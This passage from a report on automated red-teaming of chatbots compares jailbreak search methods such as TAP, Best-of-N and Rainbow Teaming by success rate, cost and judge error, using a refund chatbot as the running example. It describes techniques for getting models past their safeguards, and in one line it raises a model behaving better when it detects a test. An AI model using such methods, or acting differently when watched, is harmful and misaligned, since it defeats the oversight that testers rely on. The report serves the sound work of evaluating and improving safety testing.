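| GPT-5 | 24.1% → 24.8% | 81.1% → 45.9% | 35.2% → 15.1% | 71.1% → 65.4% | 56.6% → 31.8% |
| Llama 3-70B | 72.3% → 73.0% | 97.5% → 84.3% | 59.8% → 23.9% | 92.5% → 92.5% | 89.9% → 69.2% |
| Llama 3-8B | 61.0% → 57.9% | 83.7% → 62.9% | 52.2% → 25.2% | 93.1% → 88.7% | 76.6% → 45.3% |

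The methods used different judges, so the rates are comparable within a column but not between columns. X-Teaming's rate fell by 16 to 31 percentage points, and ActorBreaker's fell by 20 to 36. Both methods normally start again with a new character or plan when a conversation fails. The rate for Crescendo, which follows a single strategy, barely changed. It rose by five points on GPT-4o, so differences of a few points may be due to chance or the new retry settings.

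The strict test reduces the number of queries and, by banning restarts, limits X-Teaming to its first plan. A fairer test of search would let each method use its ten exchanges in any way.

In the strict test, the researchers also counted successes only when all three of their judges agreed. With so few exchanges, Crescendo, the simpler method, beat X-Teaming on three of the four targets, including GPT-4o, where it scored 67.3% to X-Teaming's 59.8%. X-Teaming won on GPT-5, the hardest target, by 25.2% to 18.3%.

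Another experiment compared using many strategies with sampling repeatedly from one. X-Teaming's planner prepared a different strategy for each run, while Crescendo kept its usual strategy and relied on random variation in the attacker's wording. Both used X-Teaming's rules for retries and rewrites. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs, and X-Teaming took longer to reach about the same rate. For the shop, ten differently worded complaints about a late kettle might therefore work as well as ten invented customers.

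This supports part of the objection. Independent runs of one good conversational strategy can match an elaborate plan, but each run is still a conversation that adapts to the target's replies, so the experiment doesn't show that resending one message would do as well.

### What branching adds at the same budget

TAP's tree search beat 40 repeated chains while sending fewer queries. This is some evidence that search beats repeated sampling on the same budget, but most of those chains were probably very short. Tempest's test of branching didn't use equal budgets.

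Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that controlling retries and restarts can help. Their method, CrescendoX, combines Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for when to rewrite, go back or start again. Under controlled budgets and with one judge, it had the highest success rate on 19 of 21 targets and beat plain Crescendo by more than 20 percentage points on several.

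In tests that swapped one part of Crescendo at a time, how messages were written mattered most, while rewriting and control of the conversation had moderate effects. A tester with a weak attacker would probably gain more from a better attacker than from a larger tree. Tests that replaced Vicuna with other attackers also suggest this.

### Best-of-N: repeated sampling with small changes

Best-of-N jailbreaking is repeated sampling with small random changes to the request. A program changes some of the spelling and capital letters, sends the request, and has a judge check the reply. It repeats this until a reply counts as a failure or it reaches N tries. It needs no attacker model and doesn't use the results of earlier tries to choose later changes.

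Hughes and colleagues tested repeated sampling on 159 HarmBench requests. With up to 10,000 tries per request, it succeeded on 89% of them against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single try with the unchanged request succeeded on 0.6% against Claude and none against Gemini.

They also re-sent the unchanged requests 500 times at the same level of randomness. The varied messages succeeded on 56% of requests against GPT-4o, 68% against Claude and 24% against Gemini. That was 22 times as many as plain repetition for GPT-4o and about 3.5 times as many for Claude and Gemini, which implies that plain repetition succeeded on roughly 2.5%, 19% and 7%, respectively. Plain repetition is therefore a weak form of repeated sampling, and a search that beats it may not beat sampling with varied messages.

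Repeating a test is useless if the replies don't vary. If the shop's chatbot always gives the same reply to the same message, sending one complaint 500 times amounts to a single test. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of different replies by the number of tries. A result near 1 means that almost every try produced a different reply.

The same paper gives exact formulas for reusing a set of stored replies. If k of M replies are failures, the chance that N of them, picked at random, include at least one is

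1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. The first failure appears on average at position (M + 1)/(k + 1). If four of 100 stored replies promise a refund, for example, a tester who reads them in random order has a 35% chance of finding one in the first ten and should expect the first at about the 20th. The shop can thus compare many budgets without paying for each test again.

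Hughes and colleagues report that Best-of-N with 100 tries cost $9 on GPT-4o and succeeded on 50% of the requests. The $9 presumably covers the whole list of requests, since otherwise each short message would have cost 9 cents. If so, each success cost about 11 cents, far below TAP's limit of $3 per goal. But TAP used the expensive GPT-4 of 2023 as its judge, and the two papers used different goals.

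TAP does much better than Best-of-N by number of queries. On GPT-4o, it averaged 16.2 queries per goal and succeeded on 94% of its 50 goals, or 88% by human labels. At the prices in the worked example, a search that long costs as much as about 67 repeated tries, while Best-of-N succeeded on 50% of its goals with 100 tries. Differences between the lists of goals could explain some of this gap, but it suggests that an attacker that reads the replies can be worth its cost.

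Running more tries also gives people more flagged replies to check. Hughes and colleagues reviewed by hand every reply that the judge flagged. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, then 10,000 tries at a goal on which the model never fails would produce ten false alarms, and 159 such goals would produce about 1,590. Reading them at two minutes each would take 53 hours.

The failures that Best-of-N finds are often hard to reproduce. When the researchers resent a successful message 100 times, it worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who tries the message only once after a fix could easily get a safe reply and wrongly conclude that the fix worked.

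Search and repeated sampling can also work together. In one version, a program like PAIR searches for a passage to put in front of many different requests, and Best-of-N then varies the combined message. Adding the passage raised the final success rate on GPT-4o from 86% to 97%. The search didn't find a useful passage for Claude, so the researchers used a long series of example exchanges instead. This reduced the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. The longer messages cost more to process, so the total cost fell by a smaller factor than the number of tries.

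### Condensing a conversation into one message

*M2S* (2025) offers another way to use fewer queries, by turning finished multi-turn conversations into single messages. The aim is to keep the high success rate of human conversations while using only one query. For the shop, a program could combine a customer's questions about exceptions, late delivery and the refund into one letter.

If the letter works, the chatbot's weakness doesn't depend on the back-and-forth. But someone had to hold the conversation first to learn which points to include, so the full cost of the letter includes that conversation and the failed ones before it, just as the cost of a TAP prompt includes the branches the program dropped. Condensed messages are most useful for retesting, because the shop can send the same letter to each new version of its chatbot.

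### Why ten tries find less than the formula predicts

GOAT's results show how unequal goals are. It succeeded on 46.6% of the JailbreakBench goals against GPT-4 in one conversation, by the figures in the Tempest paper. If every goal had that chance each time, ten conversations would succeed on

1 − 0.534¹⁰ = 99.8%

of them. The reported figure is 87.9%, which matches the 88% that Pavlova and colleagues give for GPT-4 Turbo. About 12 goals in 100 survived all ten conversations, when the formula predicts almost none.

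Perhaps GOAT can never succeed on those 12 goals. It would then have to succeed in 53% of conversations on the other 88 to reach the overall rate of 46.6%. At that rate, ten conversations would be enough for nearly all of the 88, and ten more would find almost nothing new.

The goals' chances of success might instead be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected success rate after N conversations is then N/(N + 1), which gives 50% after one and 91% after ten, close to the reported results. Twenty conversations would then raise it to 95%. Two published rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a tester could find out by running ten more conversations on the remaining goals.

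How much a search can help depends on why GOAT fails. If a goal has a small chance of success, a search that keeps partial progress may reach it with fewer queries. If GOAT's whole approach fails on a goal, the tester needs a different approach, and a tree that only varies the old one won't help. Suppose the shop's chatbot refuses every customer who gives a purchase date. Rewording the complaint won't help if it still includes the date, but a planner might write a complaint from a customer who has lost the receipt and gives no date.

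Best-of-N shows the same slowdown over a longer range. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded on 41% of requests after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000, so 100 times as many tries did not even double the rate. Hughes and colleagues describe the curve with a power law,

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b vary between models. The two results for Claude give a b of about 0.28. With chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, b would be close to 1, so the requests in this test included many more hard ones than that. Using only the first 1,000 tries, the researchers predicted the success rate after 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points on average for text, although they tended to underestimate the highest rates.

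*Escaping Alignment* (2026) notes that averaging over prompts with different chances of success is a well-known source of such curves. It finds that the success rate does not follow a clean power law, and suggests that others saw faster growth at very large N because they tested a limited number of prompts. Predicting ten times beyond the data may be reasonable, but a forecast for a million users is much less reliable.

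Requests that are harder on one model tend to be harder on others. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many tries each needed, the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means the same order. A tester could therefore use a cheap model to find the hard requests, then save the expensive search for those. But the number of tries differed widely between models, so the cheap model would be a poor guide to how many tries to budget for on another model.

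### People compared with programs

In one well-known 2024 comparison, human testers still did much better than automated attacks. A team led by Nathaniel Li at the data company Scale AI had the testers hold multi-turn conversations with defended models. According to *M2S*, the testers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench goals, while automated single-message attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against strong defences.

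That comparison set people against programs, but it also differed in a second way, because only the people could hold a conversation with the target. Later that year, GOAT used a program that could also hold conversations. It succeeded on 97% of goals against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo, with ten conversations per goal. The goals and target models were different from those in the earlier comparison, so these rates don't show that GOAT beat the human testers, but they suggest that much of the humans' advantage came from holding conversations.

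Even GOAT relied on people for its seven techniques, which its designers took from human testing and published research and described to the attacker in plain language. Its query count doesn't include the work of discovering those techniques. Pavlova and colleagues see automation as a way to test known risks at scale while people explore new ones.

In the experiment by Ganguli and colleagues, crowdworkers cost $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation and succeeded about 35% of the time, so each success cost roughly $4.30 to $5.40. TAP was limited to $3 per goal, or at most $3.33 per success on GPT-4 and $5 on Claude 3 Opus. The two therefore cost about the same at the prices of the time, but the crowdworkers tested weaker models and chose their own topics, while TAP had to achieve set goals.

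Since then, model prices have fallen much faster than wages. Experts also cost more than crowdworkers, which is why *M2S* describes human multi-turn testing as slow and expensive. If an expert earns $60 an hour and spends 30 minutes on each goal, 100 goals take 50 hours and cost $3,000.

The shop could run the search first and give the expert only the goals on which it fails. At the prices in the worked example, searching for 100 failures costs about $47, if failed searches cost no more than successful ones. If 88 searches succeed, checking their results costs another $88. The expert then spends six hours on the remaining 12 goals, which costs $360. The total is about $495. If failed searches cost ten times as much as successful ones, the total rises by only about $51.

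## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

Mehrotra and colleagues report that TAP succeeded on 94% of goals against GPT-4o. When Guo and colleagues later compared TAP with DialTree, their trained attacker, TAP succeeded on only 20% against GPT-4o. The margins of error are about seven percentage points for the first figure and six for the second, so chance does not explain the gap. But the two tests differed in many ways.

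| Condition | Mehrotra and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 50 from AdvBench | 200 from HarmBench |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Score needed | 10 out of 10 | 5 out of 5 |
| Attacker | Vicuna-13B | Not given |
| Size of the tree | Branching factor 4, width 10, depth 10 | Not given |
| Mean queries | 16.2 on GPT-4o | About 40 across the targets |
| Randomness in the target's replies | Off where possible | On |
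| Version of GPT-4o | May 2024 | Not given |

Lenient scoring by the judge in the first test explains little of the gap, because TAP still scored 88% when the researchers labelled the replies themselves. The gap is also unlikely to come from too few queries in the second test, because TAP sent more there than it had needed to score 94% in the first.

PAIR's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 78% in the first paper to 18% in the second. PAIR has no tree, so the tree settings cannot explain this drop. More likely causes are harder goals, a stricter judge, a weaker attacker, or a later version of GPT-4o that refused more often, any of which would affect both methods. The published details don't show how much each contributed.

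The ranking of the two methods was more consistent than their scores. TAP beat PAIR on GPT-4o in both papers, and on 10 of the 12 targets that Guo and colleagues tested. But its lead on GPT-4o shrank from 16 percentage points to 2.

X-Teaming, the system with a planner and several other agents, also has very different scores on GPT-4o.

| Test | Limits | Who decides success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
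| Rahman and colleagues | Ten plans of up to seven turns | GPT-4o | 94.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 50 exchanges | X-Teaming's usual type of judge | 87.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 50 exchanges | Three judges, all agreeing | 72.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to ten exchanges, no restarts | X-Teaming's usual type of judge | 71.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to ten exchanges, no restarts | Three judges, all agreeing | 59.8% |
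| Guo and colleagues | One attempt | GPT-4o | 48% |

The number of attempts explains much of the difference here. Guo and colleagues point out that the original figure was measured with ten attempts allowed per goal, and theirs with one. On four targets including GPT-4o, they found that X-Teaming's average success rate rose from 44.9% with one attempt to 69.6% with three and 78.9% with five. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the tighter limits and the stricter judging each lowered X-Teaming's success rate by about 15 percentage points, and together they lowered it by 28.

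### A different judge can change the ranking

Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn methods with each method's original settings. They counted successes first by the method's own judge, then only where three judges agreed. X-Teaming's success rate fell less than most under the stricter count.

| Method | GPT-4o, own judge | GPT-4o, all three | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
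| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 81.1% | 20.8% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 12.0% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 19.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 35.2% | 25.8% |

On GPT-4o, Chain of Attack fell from first place to third and Foot-in-the-Door from third to last. Both use yes-or-no judges, which were more lenient than the five-point judge that the other three methods use.

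The stricter figures may be too low. If each judge recognises 90% of real failures and their mistakes are independent, all three will agree on only 0.9³ = 73% of them. A lenient judge can also cause a method to find fewer full failures, because the search stops once the judge accepts a partial one. Foot-in-the-Door might have reached a full failure on some goals if its conversations had continued under a stricter judge.

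### How a search turns small judge errors into false successes

Suppose the shop's chatbot never promises a late refund, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies as promises. A test with one reply per goal would report a success rate of about 2%. A search that shows the judge 40 replies per goal gets at least one false success with probability

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 55%,

if the judge's errors are independent. The tester would then report an ASR of 55% for a chatbot that has no fault. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, up to the 340 replies that TAP can collect for one goal.

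| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | 1 reply | 10 replies | 40 replies | 340 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 29% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 18% | 82% |
| 1 in 50 | 2% | 18% | 55% | 99.9% |

To keep false successes below 5% in searches of 40 replies, the judge can wrongly flag only about one harmless reply in 780.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this problem in Best-of-N, which does not adapt to the judge's scores. The risk is greater when a method uses those scores to choose its next message, because it may find messages that the judge misgrades instead of messages that make the target fail. If the shop's judge overrates warm apologies, for example, TAP will keep the prompts that produce them and the attacker will write more like them. The errors are then no longer independent, and false successes can be more common than the table suggests.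 They can also be rarer, because if the chatbot gives nearly the same refusal 40 times, a judge that grades it correctly once will probably do so every time.

Judge errors can also make a search look worse than it is. If the judge guiding the search wrongly marks an attempt as a success, the search ends too soon, and a better judge doing the final count records a failure. This lowered TAP's reported success rate when GPT-3.5 Turbo guided the search. The same error raises the reported rate when the judge guiding the search also counts the successes.

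A second judge is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated an experiment with one model picking the most harmful of many replies and another deciding whether it counted as a success. The success rate was only modestly lower than when one model did both. But the two models had the same kind of training, so they may share many errors.

### How researchers check their judges

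Most checks compare the judge with people. Guo and colleagues took 30 conversations at random, with 132 pairs of messages and replies, and three of the paper's authors scored them by the same rules as GPT-4o. The agreement was 0.747 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If the judge and the raters each called half the replies failures, they would agree on 50% by chance. A kappa of 0.747 would then mean that they agreed on 87% and disagreed on about 17 of the 132 pairs. The raters used a five-point scale, so the actual number of disagreements may be different.

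Kappa does not separate false alarms from missed failures, and only false alarms accumulate over a search. The sample is also too small to rule out a false-alarm rate high enough to matter. Suppose 100 of the replies were harmless and GPT-4o flagged none of them. Its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, which would produce a false success in 70% of searches with 40 replies. For DialTree, which collects at most five replies per goal, the figure would be 14%.

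TAP's results suggest that GPT-4o rarely flagged harmless replies by mistake. TAP succeeded on only 4% of goals against Claude 4 Sonnet. If GPT-4o scored all of the roughly 40 replies per goal, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 1,000 of that model's harmless replies. These errors are therefore unlikely to explain DialTree's lead.

Mehrotra and colleagues checked more results by labelling the replies from all nine of their targets. Their labels lowered TAP's success rate most on PaLM-2, from 98% under GPT-4's scoring to 70%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from 76% to 80%, so GPT-4 had also missed some real failures.

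Averaged over the nine targets, TAP's success rate falls from 78% to 66% when humans rather than GPT-4 judge the responses, and PAIR's falls from 58% to 53%. TAP still does better on every target, but its average lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to 13. TAP used GPT-4's scores to choose which prompts to keep, so it may have benefited more than PAIR from GPT-4's mistakes.

Other papers compare one automated judge with another. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with HarmBench's classifier on 84.5% of X-Teaming's results but with Llama Guard 3 on only 69.1%. They note that HarmBench's classifier had agreed with people 93.2% of the time in earlier tests, which makes it the better reference. But two judges can agree often simply because both label almost everything a success. When GPT-4o was the target, X-Teaming's reported success rate was 94.3%, so a judge that labeled every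 attempt a success would have agreed with the reported result for 94.3% of the goals.

### What makes two success rates comparable

Some comparisons of attack success rates would be unfair even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues compare these rates with survival rates in medical trials. If more patients survive two years on one drug than survive three years on another, that does not show the first drug is better. Larger trials would not help, because the two rates measure different things. In red-teaming, they argue, success rates can be compared only if they measure the same quantity and each measures it accurately.

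A 2023 paper compared Generation Exploitation, which changes the settings that control a model's randomness, with GCG, and reported success rates of 89% and 31% on Llama 2-13B. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers tried 49 settings and drew eight replies with each, so every request had 392 chances to succeed. For GCG, they took one reply to the final prompt. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the 89% is weak evidence that Generation Exploitation is the stronger attack. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, using prompts drawn from the 500 it produced along the way.

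Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B 50 times each, with the randomness set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a failure. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model, with about 50 tries each, and less than 60% for many of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they cast doubt on how much the more elaborate methods add.

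A rate can also be inaccurate because the goals are poorly chosen. The same 160 requests were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but some models in the earlier study answered about half of them when asked plainly. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten requests about political activities and found one that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly allowed. The shop would make the same mistake if it counted a correct explanation of the refund policy as a failure.

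Judges cause a subtler problem when they are more accurate on one model than on another. Suppose the true failure rate on a single try is α. If the judge recognises a share t of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, the expected result is

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α).

In one of the paper's examples, two models both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. One model still gets a measured rate of 46% and the other 60%. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. A tester who knew these rates could work backwards:

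α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f),

which gives 50% for both models. This correction needs separate values of t and f for each target, and researchers rarely publish them. They may also differ between attack methods. Prompts that contain strings of nonsense, for example, can produce confused replies that a judge mistakes for failures.

Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between papers, though they can still be unfair. Guo and colleagues used the same goals and judge for TAP and DialTree, which removes two of the largest differences between papers. But they checked the judge on only 30 conversations and did not report its accuracy for each method.

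### The wording of the instructions

A red-teaming exercise also depends on what its organisers ask the testers to do. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, subject and whether they defined harm. Some asked for any bad behaviour, while others listed detailed categories.

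They then tested some of these differences. They took instructions from five real exercises for human testers and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and improved them with PAIR. They sent these to five open models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 had usable results. A single judge scored the replies from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

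| Feature of the instructions | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Each difference is a few percentage points, but some are large relative to success rates this low. Attacks written from instructions with examples succeeded about one and a half times as often as the others. In the statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target (1.31). The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a stronger commercial model as the attacker, and again when they used it as the target.

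The result for examples is less certain than it looks. The researchers controlled the kind of harm and the level of detail, but whether a version had examples or a definition depended on which of the five originals it came from, so something else about those originals could have caused the difference. A higher success rate may also reflect milder failures. An attacker told to "make the shop's chatbot break a rule" can choose an easy rule, while one told to get a refund on a 45-day-old kettle cannot.

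The attacker's instructions alone probably don't explain why TAP's success rate fell from 94% to 20%, because in the original tests TAP did almost as well without the detailed examples in those instructions. Still, Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions behind it. For example, an exercise that never mentions refunds is poor evidence that a chatbot handles refunds well.

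### Showing that a failure exists and measuring how often it occurs

If one message makes the shop's chatbot promise a late refund, and a person confirms that it did, that shows the chatbot can fail, however many other conversations go well. But one failure isn't enough to estimate how many customers will get such a promise. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats whether a system can fail and how often it will as separate questions that need different evidence.

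The same result can show that a failure is possible and give evidence that it is rare. Suppose the shop samples 520 customer conversations at random and finds one improper promise. This proves that the failure can happen, but it is also evidence for a true rate of 0.5% over 1%, because the chance of finding exactly one failure in 520 is 19% at the lower rate and only 3% at the higher one.

A random sample with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. A failure that occurs in 1% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 299 independent ones. If the shop finds no failures in about 300 such conversations, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. With 520, the limit falls to 0.57%. Such tests can easily miss rare failures. Kaur calculates that a model with a failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 73% chance of showing no failures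 on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

Comparing two models takes far more data. A tester needs about 3,700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 requests in AdvBench, the chance is only 23%.

These figures assume that the conversations are independent, that they are a random sample of the ones the claim is about, and that the judge misses nothing. A judge that recognises only 80% of failures raises a limit of 1% to 1.25%. Similar requests also carry less information than their number suggests. If a list contains groups of m similar requests and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, a common correction divides the number of requests by

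1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 requests are worth about 274 independent ones.

Benchmarks are not random samples of real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The benchmark requests may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

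### Why the limit does not apply to a failed search

Suppose TAP sends the shop's chatbot 300 messages and gets no promise of a refund. This doesn't show that the failure rate is below 1%, because the messages aren't independent. The attacker bases each one on earlier replies, and dozens may be versions of the same excuse about late delivery. If the chatbot handles that excuse well, those messages all fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive search as one trial. To get a second trial, the tester has to start again without using anything from the first.

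The messages also come from the attacker, not customers. All 300 might be threats and sob stories, while the chatbot gives refunds to one in 20 customers who politely mention a hospital stay. A successful search doesn't measure frequency either, since success on the 300th message doesn't mean that one customer in 300 will get a refund.

What a failed search is worth depends on how good the search is at finding faults. Let q₁ be the chance that it reports a success against a model with the fault, and q₀ the chance that it reports one against a sound model. After n separate searches that all fail, the odds that the model has the fault are multiplied by

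[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Kaur gives an invented example with q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10%. One failed search then divides the odds that the model is faulty by nine, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean random requests provide in deciding whether the failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. If q₀ is 85% instead, one failed search divides the odds by only 1.5. Both searches succeed against 90% of faulty models, so a high success rate alone doesn't make a search informative.

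The shop can estimate both numbers. To estimate q₁, it could plant a known weakness in a copy of the chatbot, such as an instruction to make exceptions for late deliveries, and count how many of 20 separate searches find it. To estimate q₀, it could run the searches on a simple program that always refuses late refunds, where every reported success must be a mistake by the judge. The estimate of q₁ is valid only for weaknesses like the planted one. It will also be too high if the real chatbot detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

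False alarms weaken the evidence from both successful and failed searches. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of replies and a search collects 40 replies, q₀ is about 55%. With q₁ at 90%, a reported success then multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1.6, and a failed search divides them by 4.5. If a person checks every reported success and this lowers q₀ to 1% without rejecting any real failures, a success multiplies the odds by 90.

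### What a report should state

Many reports leave out basic counts. In a first look at nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. One of the documents, for Anthropic's Claude 2, reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal for four of 328 prompts. The testers drew five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the document does not give the number of harmful responses, so a reader can work out the share of prompts that caused a failure but not how often a user would see one.

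The table combines recommendations by Chouldechova and colleagues, Kaur and Feffer and colleagues with the details missing from the comparisons above.

| What to state | Example for the shop |
|---|---|
| The goals, and the rule each one breaks | A promised refund after day 30 |
| The target's version, instructions and settings | The chatbot's release date, its refund policy and how random its replies are |
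| The attacker and its instructions | The model that plays the customer, and the full text it receives |
| The limits of the search | Branching factor, width, depth, maximum queries and number of restarts |
| The judge and its threshold | Whether "I'm sure we can sort something out" counts as a promise, and whether the same judge guided the search |
| The judge's errors for each target and method | Share of real promises missed, and share of harmless replies flagged |
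| The unit and the exact counts | 12 of 50 goals, with one search each and 1,900 replies in all |
| A simple baseline | Results from resending plain requests with the same budget |
| Results on a faulty and a sound version | How often the search finds a planted weakness, and how often it reports one that isn't there |

Some testers can't publish their instructions because other people might misuse them. Feffer and colleagues suggest that these testers describe the instructions instead, using the 13 features from the review.

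Testers should also keep every reply and its score, since Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a poor comparison without these records. For example, someone who had the replies from both TAP experiments could score them all with the same judge and find out how much of the difference between 94% and 20% came from the judging.

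## Which kinds of failure do these methods find, and which do they miss?

Most of the searches described so far can only find failures that somebody has already written down. TAP, Tempest and X-Teaming run a separate search for each goal on a list such as HarmBench, so a success shows that the attacker can cause a known kind of failure. Suppose the only goal on the shop's list is to get a late refund, but the chatbot also gives a discount code to anyone who asks. TAP would never report this, because its off-topic check would delete any message asking for a discount before the chatbot could answer.

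Writing the list of requests also takes work. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) points out that with PAIR and TAP, the human effort grows in proportion to the number of test prompts a developer wants. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) adds that a developer can train a model to refuse the listed requests. A better score may then mean only that the model has memorised them.

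### Why the best branches tend to look alike

Beam search narrows the results further. With TAP's usual settings, the attacker writes four versions of each prompt and the program keeps ten. If one excuse scores slightly better than the others at the start, it can have 16 descendants two levels later, enough to fill all ten places. The program then drops every other excuse, and it stops at the first success. The shop learns that its chatbot gives in to complaints about late delivery, but not whether it also gives in to a customer who claims a colleague agreed.

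*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* measured how varied TAP's successes were. A model sorted the successful prompts into a fixed set of strategies, such as persuasion and deliberate misspelling, and role-play dominated. The paper summarises the imbalance with a chi-square value,

χ² = the sum over all strategies of (observed − expected)² / expected,

where the expected figure is the same for every strategy. Equal use of all the strategies gives 0, and higher values mean that a few strategies dominate. TAP averaged 6.38, compared with 1.87 for the paper's own method, which uses several attackers with different characters.

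TAP may rely on role-play mainly for reasons other than pruning. Its instructions give the attacker the same two examples on every run, whereas the other method gives each attacker its own selection of strategies. Role-play may also have been the most effective strategy.

### A grid with a place for each kind of prompt

Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) prevents one effective kind of prompt from filling the whole collection. It stores prompts in a grid, with one feature of the prompt along each side, and keeps only the best prompt in each cell. The main experiments used ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack, giving 100 cells.

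A grid for the shop might have three rules the chatbot could break and three approaches a customer could take. Each cell below shows the chatbot's reply to the best message so far.

| Rule | Complains of late delivery | Mentions long loyalty | Says a colleague agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund after 30 days | Promises a refund | Refuses | Says exceptions exist |
| No refund without a receipt | Refuses | Refuses | Promises a refund |
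| No discount above 10% | (empty) | Offers 20% | Refuses |

In each round, the program picks a stored message at random and chooses a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current messages work badly. Suppose it picks the message in the top left cell, a complaint about late delivery, and chooses the empty cell. A model rewrites the complaint to ask for a large discount, the chatbot offers 15%, and the program stores the new message.

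In the next round, the program takes the message about a colleague who agreed to a refund without a receipt and has the model rewrite it as a request for a late refund. The chatbot promises the refund. The judge compares this reply with the one in the destination cell, which said only that exceptions exist, and the new message replaces the old one. Five of the nine cells now hold a failure. A beam search with a width of two would have kept only two of these messages.

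After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew an unsafe reply from Llama 2-7B or Llama 3-8B, and 98% drew one from two other small models. These are percentages of stored prompts, so they aren't comparable with TAP's percentage of goals. Rewriting prompts from other cells worked better than writing new ones from scratch or improving each cell separately.

Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR on the 100 JailbreakBench goals, with Llama 2-7B as the target. Rainbow Teaming generated 1,000 prompts, and PAIR generated 2,000 with the same attacker model. According to Llama Guard, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 goals and PAIR on 11. According to JailbreakBench's own classifier, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on only 7 and PAIR on 1. Rainbow Teaming did better by both measures, but the number of successes varied greatly with the classifier.

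The grid alone does not guarantee variety, because small variations of one prompt can fill many cells. The program therefore discards any new prompt whose wording is too close to that of the prompt it came from, which removed about 24% of new prompts. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became more repetitive, with Self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording, rising from 0.42 to 0.79.

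The researchers then trained Llama 2-7B to refuse prompts from 12 finished grids. On 300 prompts from three other grids, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, the prompts in the new grid succeeded 39% of the time. Developers who retest a fix only with prompts like the old ones could therefore miss many remaining failures.

A person still has to choose the rows and columns. The shop's grid has no row for revealing another customer's address, so the program would not look for that failure. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt above a quality threshold instead of one per cell, which stores more examples of each kind but doesn't add new kinds.

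### Giving each attacker a different character

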